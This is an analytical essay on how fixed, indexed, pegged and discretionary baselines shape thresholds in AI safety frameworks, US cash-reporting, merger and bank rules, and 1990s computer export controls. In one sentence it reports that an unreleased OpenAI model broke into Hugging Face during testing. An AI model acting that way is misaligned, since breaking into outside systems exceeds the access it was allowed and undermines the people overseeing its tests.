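# Fixed and moving baselines in AI capability and risk thresholds

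## What a baseline is and how it can move

In AI policy, a threshold is a level that triggers a duty, restriction or safeguard when crossed. Governments write thresholds into laws and export controls, and AI companies write them into safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a dangerous model would require. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs to the class with extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to a "baseline of tools available in 2021". A model at that level needs safeguards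 against misuse before release.

Anyone with the training records can calculate whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. OpenAI's threshold requires comparing people who have the model with people equipped as they would have been in 2021. Both thresholds are fixed, but as methods, prices and rival products change, each can come to capture models that its drafters did not have in mind. Baseline drift is a change in what a threshold captures, whether because the threshold itself moves or because the circumstances around it change.

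### Terms

A baseline is the reference point a rule-maker uses to define or measure a threshold. The baseline is the 2021 toolkit for OpenAI's threshold and the stated number of operations for the EU's.

The EU's line also uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk a rule addresses. The proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts. By a common rule of thumb, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU's line.

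A count of operations doesn't measure how well the developer uses them. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get a more capable model from the same compute, is the main reason a compute threshold becomes outdated.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, the total, and explains why developers tend to use marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating total risk, but comparing two situations can be informative even when both totals are uncertain.

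Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It measures how much better people do a task with a model than with the comparison tools. If novices with a search engine complete 20 percent of the steps in a laboratory protocol, and similar novices with a model complete 35 percent, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Evaluators use uplift as evidence of marginal risk, but estimating that risk from uplift requires further assumptions, such as how many people would attempt the task.

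### Four designs

Let T(t) be the threshold at time t and T0 its value at the start. The simplest design is a fixed baseline:

T(t) = T0

A fixed baseline is a number or date that stays the same until someone amends the rule. Companies know years ahead what it will be, and nobody can change it quietly. Whether it still matches the risk depends entirely on changes outside the rule.

An indexed baseline moves automatically with a published series I, such as consumer prices or national product:

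T(t) = T0 · I(t)/I(0)

If a $100 million spending threshold is indexed to consumer prices and the index rises from 200 to 220, the threshold becomes $110 million without a vote. The weakness of this index is that consumer prices have little to do with the price of computing. If a dollar comes to buy twice as many operations, the inflation adjustment loosens the limit on compute, which is what matters, because a developer just under the threshold can afford about 2.2 times the original compute instead of 2 times.

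A pegged baseline moves with another actor's or the field's current level, L:

T(t) = k · L(t)

The threshold is k times L, where L might be the largest training run to date or a rival's best chip, and k is a chosen fraction or multiple. If k is 0.1 and the largest run used 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^25. When the leader trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25, and the rule no longer covers a model trained with 2 × 10^25, although the model itself has not changed. Tying the threshold to L keeps the rule focused on the frontier, but it also gives control of the threshold to whoever holds the record, who may not care where it ends up.

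Under discretionary revision, an official or a company has to decide on each change:

T(t) = Tj, from the date of decision j until the next one

Between decisions to move it, the baseline works exactly like a fixed one. The EU's threshold fits both this design and the first, because the European Commission has the task of amending it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure.

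Companies can also revise their frameworks, with fewer formalities, so a baseline that a company has fixed at 2021 stays there only until the company changes it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's newest model.

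Real proposals mix the designs. On November 30, 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. In the notation above this is a peg with two moving parts:

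T(t) = k(t) · h(t)

Here h is human ability, and k is the permitted multiple, which someone would have to decide to raise. Altman and Brockman give no starting value for k and do not settle who would check compliance. Another difficulty is that if people count as more able because they work with AI, progress in AI raises h and therefore the limit on AI.

### Thresholds as differences

Marginal-risk rules have a form of their own. Let x(t) be the risk, or the measured performance, with the new model, and b(t) the same quantity at the baseline. The rule triggers when

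x(t) − b(t) ≥ d

where d is the largest increase that the rule-maker will tolerate without further safeguards. Moving b to the other side gives x(t) ≥ b(t) + d, which is an ordinary threshold with T(t) = b(t) + d. So a company can leave d untouched for years and still loosen its rule, if b rises.

Whether and how b moves depends on what the drafters chose for it. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as candidates. An earlier date gives a fixed b, while a competitor's model gives a pegged one. The company's previous model also works like a peg, but the company sets the pace at which it moves through its own releases. Human performance can move too, because it depends on which humans are measured and what tools they use.

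*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two broad types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of published safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. This makes their statements about marginal risk hard to compare, because a model can add little risk relative to one baseline but not the other.

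### What can drift

Three different things can change while people go on speaking of the same threshold.

A baseline moves most visibly when its number changes through indexing, a peg or an amendment, because anyone can look up the old and new figures.

Less visibly, each unit of the proxy can come to yield more capability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods make each operation twice as effective every year. After three years, 10^25 operations achieve what 8 × 10^25 would have achieved at the start, and 1.25 × 10^24 are enough to build what once took 10^25. A threshold fixed at 10^25 operations therefore marks a higher level of capability than it did at the start. Such gains need not come from the main training run. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI pointed to advances in reasoning that unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Cheaper hardware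 doesn't change what an operation yields, but it lowers the price of each one, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold.

One response is to change the proxy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and build shared safety standards on it. Perplexity measures the result of training, so it reflects gains from better methods as readily as gains from more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the AI evaluation group METR who had doubts about perplexity as the exact metric but called it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. That seems right, but perplexity is also a proxy. The score depends on which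 text the developer tests on, and a base model's score misses whatever later training and added tools contribute.

The comparison group can also change. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model does for a "novice", which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The comparison fixes the available tools at 2021, but a novice in 2026 may have learned the basics with an AI tutor. In the EU's case, the group is a set of models. The European Commission explains that the Act is meant to catch models that are among the most advanced "at that point in time", and that which models belong to this class may change. The number used to identify the class is absolute, so it can stop matching the most advanced models even if the law stays the same.

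### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold is over-inclusive when it captures cases outside the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. Drift can produce either error, and the same threshold can have both at once.

If a threshold stays fixed at 10^25 operations while the largest training run grows from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27, a model just over the threshold goes from using about a fifth of the largest run's compute to about a five-hundredth. The threshold becomes over-inclusive if its purpose is to supervise the most advanced models. Methods may also improve over the same years, so that a developer can reach the capability that first worried the drafters with 2 × 10^24 operations. The threshold then becomes under-inclusive if its purpose is to supervise every model with that capability. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

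Disputes over whether a threshold is out of date are therefore often about what it was for. The Commission also explains that it expects the class of covered models to reflect "potential societal adaptation" as well as the state of the art. If hospitals, software vendors and police learn to cope with a capability, it becomes less dangerous, and even a threshold that tracked capability perfectly would start to cover too many models.

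### Ten small steps

The choice of baseline matters most when risk grows in small increments. Suppose the yearly chance of some severe harm is 1 percent with a starting model, and each of the next ten models adds 3 percentage points. The rule requires new safeguards when a model adds 5 points or more (d = 5).

| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting model |
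|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3 points, no trigger | 3 points, no trigger |
| 2 | 7% | 3 points, no trigger | 6 points, trigger |
| 3 | 10% | 3 points, no trigger | 9 points, trigger |
| 5 | 16% | 3 points, no trigger | 15 points, trigger |
| 10 | 31% | 3 points, no trigger | 30 points, trigger |

Every model passes when it is compared with its predecessor, but the risk still rises from 1 percent to 31 percent. The second release triggers the rule if the comparison is with the frozen starting model instead. In general, suppose each step adds r to the risk and the rule triggers at an increase of d. If r is smaller than d, the previous-model rule never triggers, however many steps there are. The frozen rule triggers at the first step n for which n · r reaches d.

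Whether a developer triggers the previous-model rule also depends on how often it releases models. A single model that adds 6 points of risk triggers the rule, but two successive models that add 3 points each do not, even though the total increase is the same. A developer that releases models frequently can therefore stay below the threshold without trying to evade it.

Real risks will not add up this neatly, and nobody can measure them to the percentage point, but the mechanism does not depend on that. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same outcome in general terms, with each model seeming incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also mention a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be, overall, at least as good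 as the existing state of the art. A moving baseline lets risk climb only when it is combined with a positive allowance. The transport baseline also moves, but it does no comparable harm because d is zero, so no step adds risk that could accumulate.

The frozen baseline also has a drawback, which is that every model from the second release on triggers it, even an eleventh that adds nothing to the tenth. A developer can report both the comparison with the frozen baseline, which shows how far things have gone, and the comparison with the previous model, which shows whether a particular release made matters worse.

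### Shifting baseline syndrome

The idea of a moving baseline is older than AI policy. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described it in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the fish stocks and mix of species it found at the start of its career, and measures change from there. Stocks decline during that career, and the next generation treats the depleted state as normal. As a result, the long decline goes unnoticed even if every generation measures its own losses correctly.

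Pauly's evidence included a story about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, and complained that bluefin tuna got tangled in his nets. A scientist who began work decades later would have had no reason to think that tuna had ever been common there. To correct for this, Pauly proposed using such accounts in fisheries science, much as astronomers still use ancient records of comets and supernovae.

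In the fisheries case, the baseline moved because people retired and their memories were lost. A safety rule that compares each model only with the last one has the same effect by design, and in months instead of generations. Pauly's remedy also applies here, but it takes some foresight, because a developer can compare its tenth model with its first only if it has kept the first model, or the tests and their results.

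## Dollar thresholds in banking and merger law

US banking and merger law relied on dollar thresholds for decades before legislators wrote dollar figures into AI laws. The Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972 and has not changed it since. In 2000, Congress tied the merger notification threshold to gross national product. Congress set a $50 billion threshold for large banks in 2010 and raised it to $250 billion in 2018.

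### Cash reports

Banks, casinos and money services businesses must send the Treasury a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The reports go into a database that police and prosecutors can search. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which called for reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement but did not specify an amount. Officials could therefore have proposed a new figure at any time since.

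In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money, so the threshold had lost about 86 percent of its real value. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), estimated that $10,000 in 1970 was worth nearly $80,000 in 2025 money.

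Institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation contributed to the increase, as did software that catches transactions tellers used to miss, while the shift to card payments probably reduced filings. GAO found that adjusting the Treasury's 1972 threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90 percent of the reports in every year since 2014.

By the end of 2023, law enforcement agencies had used the Treasury's main portal to access about 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports that institutions had filed since 2014. That figure could be too low, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, or too high, because some systems log an access when nobody has read anything. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies called the reports important to their work, and 76 percent expected a higher threshold to hurt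 their ability to fight crime. These answers are compatible with the low access rate because investigators use the database to look up names, and they can't know in advance which names they will need.

About 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked with similar efficiency from suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect a crime. Congress authorized that system only in 1992, twenty years after the Treasury chose its threshold. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would not have accounted for this new source of information.

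No correction to the $10,000 threshold would now be neutral. Raising it to restore its 1972 value would remove most of a database that police have come to rely on, and about half of the agencies told GAO that they would benefit from an even lower threshold. Leaving it at $10,000 keeps a rule that is much stricter than the original, although nobody voted to make it stricter.

GAO argued as early as 1994, in *Money Laundering*, that the number of reports could and should be reduced. Treasury studies in 2004 and 2019 led to no changes, and the department missed Congress's January 2022 deadline for reviewing the threshold. Throughout this period, officials could have revised the threshold at their own discretion but did not.

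Both houses of Congress now have bills to raise the threshold. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act would set it at $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years (*Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* has the same figure and interval. The $30,000 figure is only about two-fifths of the inflation-adjusted amount, although supporters cite inflation as a reason for the increase. Indexing would therefore preserve a new compromise.

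The Treasury might act first. Lawmakers of both parties pressed the head of its financial crimes unit on the issue in July 2026 (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds that take account of how long a bank has known its customer. That would go beyond correcting for inflation, because the rules would treat a $15,000 deposit as less worrying if it came from a long-standing customer.

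### Splitting a transaction

A person with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000. US law addresses this in two ways.

Since 1987 the Treasury has required institutions to add transactions together if they know that the same person is behind them and the total passes $10,000 in one business day. Three deposits that together pass $10,000 produce a report if they are made at three branches on a Monday, but not if they are spread over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. But breaking up transactions to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money is legitimate, and a bank that suspects it must file a suspicious activity report. Banks and other institutions flagged more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 through 2023.

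Several law enforcement officials told GAO that much of the $10,000 threshold's value is that criminals know about it and draw attention to themselves by trying to stay under it. The threshold has stood for fifty years, so it is hard for a suspect to claim ignorance of it. Homeland Security Investigations worried that raising it would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the limit.

The remedies also create problems. One large bank told GAO that it records who makes each transaction of $500 or more, in case later transactions that day push the total over $10,000. Another described reports with more than 750 parties, which investigators find hard to use. Some customers split a deposit only because they dislike giving personal details, and the bank may then have to report them as suspicious.

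### Merger filings

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger or acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and wait before completing it. Amendments in 2000 set the basic threshold for the size of a transaction at $50 million and told the FTC to adjust it every year in line with gross national product (GNP), the total output of a country's residents. The comparison year is the fiscal year that ended in September 2003, so the threshold for 2026 is

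T(2026) = $50 million × GNP(fiscal 2025) / GNP(fiscal 2003)

The ratio is about 2.678, according to the conversion table in the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), and $50 million × 2.678 is $133.9 million. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 threshold as $126.4 million and the increase as 5.93 percent, and $126.4 million × 1.0593 is also $133.9 million. The new threshold took effect on February 17, 2026, without a vote or a public dispute over the amount.

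GNP grows with output as well as with prices, so this index raises the threshold's real value over time. By contrast, the asset thresholds in the Community Reinvestment Act, which concerns lending by banks in their local communities, follow consumer prices. They rose 2.51 percent for 2026, according to the notice from the FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits). At that rate the merger threshold would have reached only $129.6 million, and companies would have had to report a $131 million deal that they can now complete without filing. The gap since 2003 is much larger. Consumer prices rose by roughly three-quarters over that period, which would put the threshold near $87 million.

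An index that tracks the size of the economy suits a rule about deals that are large relative to the economy. However, competition takes place in particular markets, and a $100 million purchase can combine the only two makers of a specialized product. The authorities can still challenge such a deal, but they won't receive advance notice of it. Congress's 2022 reform of merger filing fees adjusts the size brackets by GNP and the fees by consumer prices, evidently because Congress thought different amounts called for different indices.

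GNP can also fall. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the basic threshold dropped from $65.2 million to $63.4 million.

Splitting is harder here than with cash, because the test is based on the buyer's total holdings after the purchase. A buyer that acquires $80 million of a company's shares and later wants $80 million more has to file before the second purchase, and waiting a day between purchases does not avoid the filing. FTC rules also require officials to disregard any device meant to avoid filing and to judge the deal by its substance.

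### The line for large banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Act imposed stricter standards on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold it did not index. These companies had to undergo stress tests, meet tougher requirements for capital and liquid assets, and plan for their own orderly failure.

Regional banks complained that the threshold subjected them to the same rules as the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise it, arguing that banks like his posed no risk to the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

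Inflation explains very little of that change. Consumer prices rose about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, which would have raised the threshold to roughly $58 billion, and even adjusting for growth in nominal GDP would have left it under $70 billion. The remaining $180 billion or more reflected a judgment about which banks are dangerous. Because only Congress could change the number, a bill to update it also reopened the question of how many banks should face the stricter standards, and opponents fought the bill over that question.

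The argument returned in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months. All three had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the 2018 law within days of the first failure. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, put much of the responsibility on Silicon Valley Bank's managers and on slow supervisors. It also concluded that the looser rules the Fed wrote after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision.

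Defenders of the law reasonably replied that the Fed had kept the power to apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion in assets and chose to use it lightly. The Fed's stress tests in those years also assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, but rising rates sharply reduced the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds.

Total assets were in any case a poor measure of Silicon Valley Bank's fragility. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so its customers had reason to run, and they withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. Online banking had allowed money to leave much faster than in earlier bank runs, which made a dollar of deposits riskier. Adjusting the old threshold for inflation would have kept the bank under the stricter standards, but only because of its size, and would not have accounted for this added risk.

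### Indexing bank thresholds since 2025

In November 2025 the FDIC adopted a rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, that updates many of its thresholds for past inflation and indexes most of them from then on. The rule adjusts the indexed thresholds every two years by the change in a consumer price index for urban wage earners, or sooner if prices have risen more than 8 percent since the last adjustment. With inflation at 2.5 percent a year, a $1 billion threshold would rise to about $1.05 billion at the first adjustment.

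The FDIC's main reason for the rule was that a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller banks "solely as a result of growth in price levels", with no change in their real size or risk. It also wanted predictability. Occasional updates are hard for banks to anticipate, yearly updates make them keep reviewing their practices, and long intervals between updates produce large jumps. The rule cannot change thresholds that Congress set by statute, such as the $250 billion threshold for stress tests.

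Some commenters on the proposal supported the updates but feared that they would perpetuate "outdated or arbitrary policy design choices". The FDIC replied that it had considered each threshold's purpose as well as inflation, and it raised some thresholds by more than inflation required. One threshold for audit committees went from $1 billion to $5 billion, according to RegReport's *FDIC bumps independent audit reporting threshold to $1 billion; more* (2025).

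Federal Reserve officials have been arguing over which index to use. In January 2026, Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, called nominal gross domestic product, which includes both growth and inflation, "a simple solution," Banking Dive reported. Governor Christopher Waller gave the reason for using it in a March statement (Federal Reserve, 2026), saying that a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy, not its absolute size. The Fed's proposals that month used nominal GDP for the extra capital required of the largest banks and consumer prices for various other thresholds.

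Waller's argument is a good one when the concern is the danger that a failing bank poses to everyone else, but the choice of index has large consequences. If the economy grows 5 percent a year in current dollars and prices rise 2.5 percent, a $100 billion threshold reaches $163 billion after ten years if it is indexed to the economy and $128 billion if it is indexed to prices. A bank with $150 billion in assets would then be exempt under the first index and covered under the second.

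The starting date matters as much. The Fed last set its main size categories in 2019, when it carried out the 2018 law. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that adjusting them for GDP growth since then would raise them by 41.8 percent, moving the $100 billion line to about $142 billion. Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion when it failed, would fall below that new line. Adjusting from 2019 assumes that the 2019 lines were right, which the critics of 2023 deny.

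The Fed has not settled how to update its thresholds. In October 2026 it was planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). By December it was considering adjusting the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Bowman has also said that an outside analysis of Silicon Valley Bank's failure is under way (American Banker, *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*).

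## US export limits on high-performance computers before 2022

US limits on computer exports could go out of date within months because computers were getting faster quickly, whereas inflation took decades to erode the dollar thresholds in banking. From 1991 to 2006, the Commerce Department used a single performance number to decide which computers needed an export license. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, by a factor of almost a thousand in all, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

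The US government limited exports of fast computers because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, and help intelligence agencies break codes. People also use the same machines to forecast the weather and run company databases, so the government wanted US firms to sell them to most of the world but wanted to keep the fastest ones away from foreign weapons programs.

### Counting theoretical operations

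The number was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), an estimate of the most operations a computer could perform in a second, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a machine's design without running any programs.

A chip's clock rate largely determined the rating. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the formula ignored how quickly a processor fetches data from memory and how quickly processors exchange results. Government, industry and academic experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

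In 1992 exporters needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 the limit rose to 1,500 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licenses. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Central and Eastern Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Sales to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were practically impossible.

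Most of the later disputes concerned Tier 3. The table gives the Tier 3 limits in MTOPS. It also gives a lower level, which a 1997 law created, above which exporters had to notify the government before a sale.

| Announced | License limit, civilian buyers in Tier 3 | Advance notice level |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | none |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
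| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Ordinary processors kept overtaking these limits because each limit was an absolute speed. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that fall, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. Without another increase in the limit, a four-processor machine would have needed a license officials had meant for supercomputers. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 civilian limit.

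### The 1998 act and its waiting period

Diamond reported in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that American computers had reached Russia and China, possibly for use in nuclear weapons programs. In one case Russia evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Congress responded with provisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

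The act used the existing list of Tier 3 countries. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the act's text. Anyone planning to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to tell the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency. If any of the five objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery.

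The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The report had to cover how widely other countries already sold computers between the old and new levels, all militarily significant uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on US national security. Removing a country from Tier 3 required a separate report and a 120-day wait. The act barred the president from removing some countries, including Russia and China, the two nuclear powers outside NATO that the nonproliferation treaty recognizes.

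Apple released its Power Mac G4 desktop on August 31, 1999, and the 450 MHz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. Clinton (1999) had announced higher levels in July, but the new notice level of 6,500 MTOPS took effect only in early 2000. Until then, Apple had to give notice before selling the computer to civilian buyers in Tier 3. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* calls this a ban, which overstates it, since the license limit for civilian buyers was well above the G4's rating.

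The government also began to propose new increases before earlier ones had taken effect. The notice level of 28,000 that the president chose in August 2000 took effect on February 26, 2001. By then Clinton (2001) had already told Congress, in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports*, that the level should be 85,000. Exporters were therefore giving notice of some sales for which the government no longer thought notice was necessary.

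The trade association CCIA (2000) urged Congress to eliminate or drastically cut the delay, and said that a focus on MTOPS and widely available technology was "pointless". Computer companies wanted a 30-day wait but accepted 60 days as a compromise, according to the political scientist Frank Baumgartner (2005, in *Computer Export Controls*). Congress adopted the 60-day period in October 2000.

The act also wrote the proxy, MTOPS, into law. By 2000, experts in government and industry agreed that the measure was outdated, but the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that the law required it. In January 2001 Clinton said he favored ending the computer controls but kept them because of the act. In May 2003 the House rejected an attempt to repeal the act's provisions, with 207 votes for repeal and 217 against.

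### Whether the increases rested on a security analysis

GAO reviewed the president's reports to Congress and repeatedly found that they did not provide the information the act required. GAO's *Export Controls* (November 1999) stated that the July 1999 report implied a greater foreign supply of fast computers than the evidence supported. US companies and their partners still dominated most of the market.

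For the August 2000 increase, the administration relied on a study that listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but its report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase freed from licensing. The report did not assess how access to computers in that range would affect any particular country's weapons programs.

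To justify the 2002 increase, the administration told Congress that ten companies would make servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors widely available by early 2002. Such a server would be rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the ten companies and found in May 2002 that only Unisys was making one. Several others had no plans to, because they saw little software or demand for such a powerful machine. The administration's forecast came from an industry coalition whose co-chairman was Unisys's director of government affairs. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply.

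Defense officials told GAO that the new level was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military applications. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

Defense officials replied that an inventory of military applications might be impossible to compile, and they doubted its value. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but said that governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. GAO was right that the administration had not done what the law required, but that does not prove the old limits would have kept useful computing power from anyone. Whether they would have depends on how the government should choose a limit.

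### Foreign supply, mass markets and military need

Participants in the debate used three different tests for where to set the limit. Under a foreign-availability test, the government stops controlling a computer once other countries sell enough comparable machines to make US controls ineffective. Under a mass-market test, it stops controlling a computer once manufacturers sell so many that nobody can keep track of them. Under a military-need test, it sets the limit below the computing power needed for an important weapons task.

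The foreign-availability and mass-market tests are pegged baselines. They tie the limit to the best machine that foreign companies sell, or the best chip in mass production, regardless of what it could be used for. The two tests can conflict. A popular server made only by US companies passes the mass-market test but fails the foreign-availability test. In 2001 Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers in the 190,000 MTOPS range to China, Russia or India, so a strict foreign-availability test would have counted against the 2002 increase.

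The administration revised the limit at its own discretion, using something close to the mass-market test. In August 2000, it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Legislation before the Senate that year would have written both pegged tests into law and required the government to lift export controls on any product that met them, according to *Senate Hearing 106-596*.

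Sandia National Laboratory described a more mechanical version, in which the government would determine every six months, or when industry asked, which US processors had recently entered mass production, and would set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. If the multiple were 8, a new 6,100 MTOPS chip would put the limit at 48,800 MTOPS. Other experts suggested requiring licenses only for machines fast enough to join the Top500, a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Industry representatives and Commerce's technical advisers also discussed counting processors and requiring a license for any machine with eight or more, for example. The permitted speed would then rise with each generation of chips even if the processor count stayed fixed. A US official objected that an index of sales had no basis in national security, and the same is true of these three proposals.

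The military-need test is a roughly fixed baseline, because a given calculation does not get bigger when chips get faster. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer. In April 2001 the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The license limit for China was then 85,000 MTOPS.

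The minimum computing power an application needs is hard to measure. The 1998 study that listed the 172 applications warned that a program run on one machine might also have run on a slower one. Defense officials also said that designers use whatever computing power they have. A list of the computers that weapons laboratories use will therefore include faster machines as the market advances, even if the minimum requirement stays the same.

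The study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, combined these considerations. It held that controls can work only if important military problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the skill to pursue those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. In symbols, let A(t) be the performance that a country of concern can obtain whatever the United States does, and let N be the performance that the military task requires. A license limit T is useful only if

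A(t) ≤ T < N

A limit below A burdens exporters without denying buyers anything, and a limit at or above N lets buyers get the machines they need. N stays roughly constant while A rises, so the gap between them narrows and eventually disappears.

The gap between the computers available worldwide and those needed for military applications was already narrow when the tiers began. *Building on the Basics* (1995), an earlier Stanford study, estimated that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be available worldwide by 1997, while many military applications ran at about 7,000 or at 10,000 and above (GAO 1998). The civilian limit of 7,000 was at the bottom of that military range. By 1998 Goodman and colleagues considered controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

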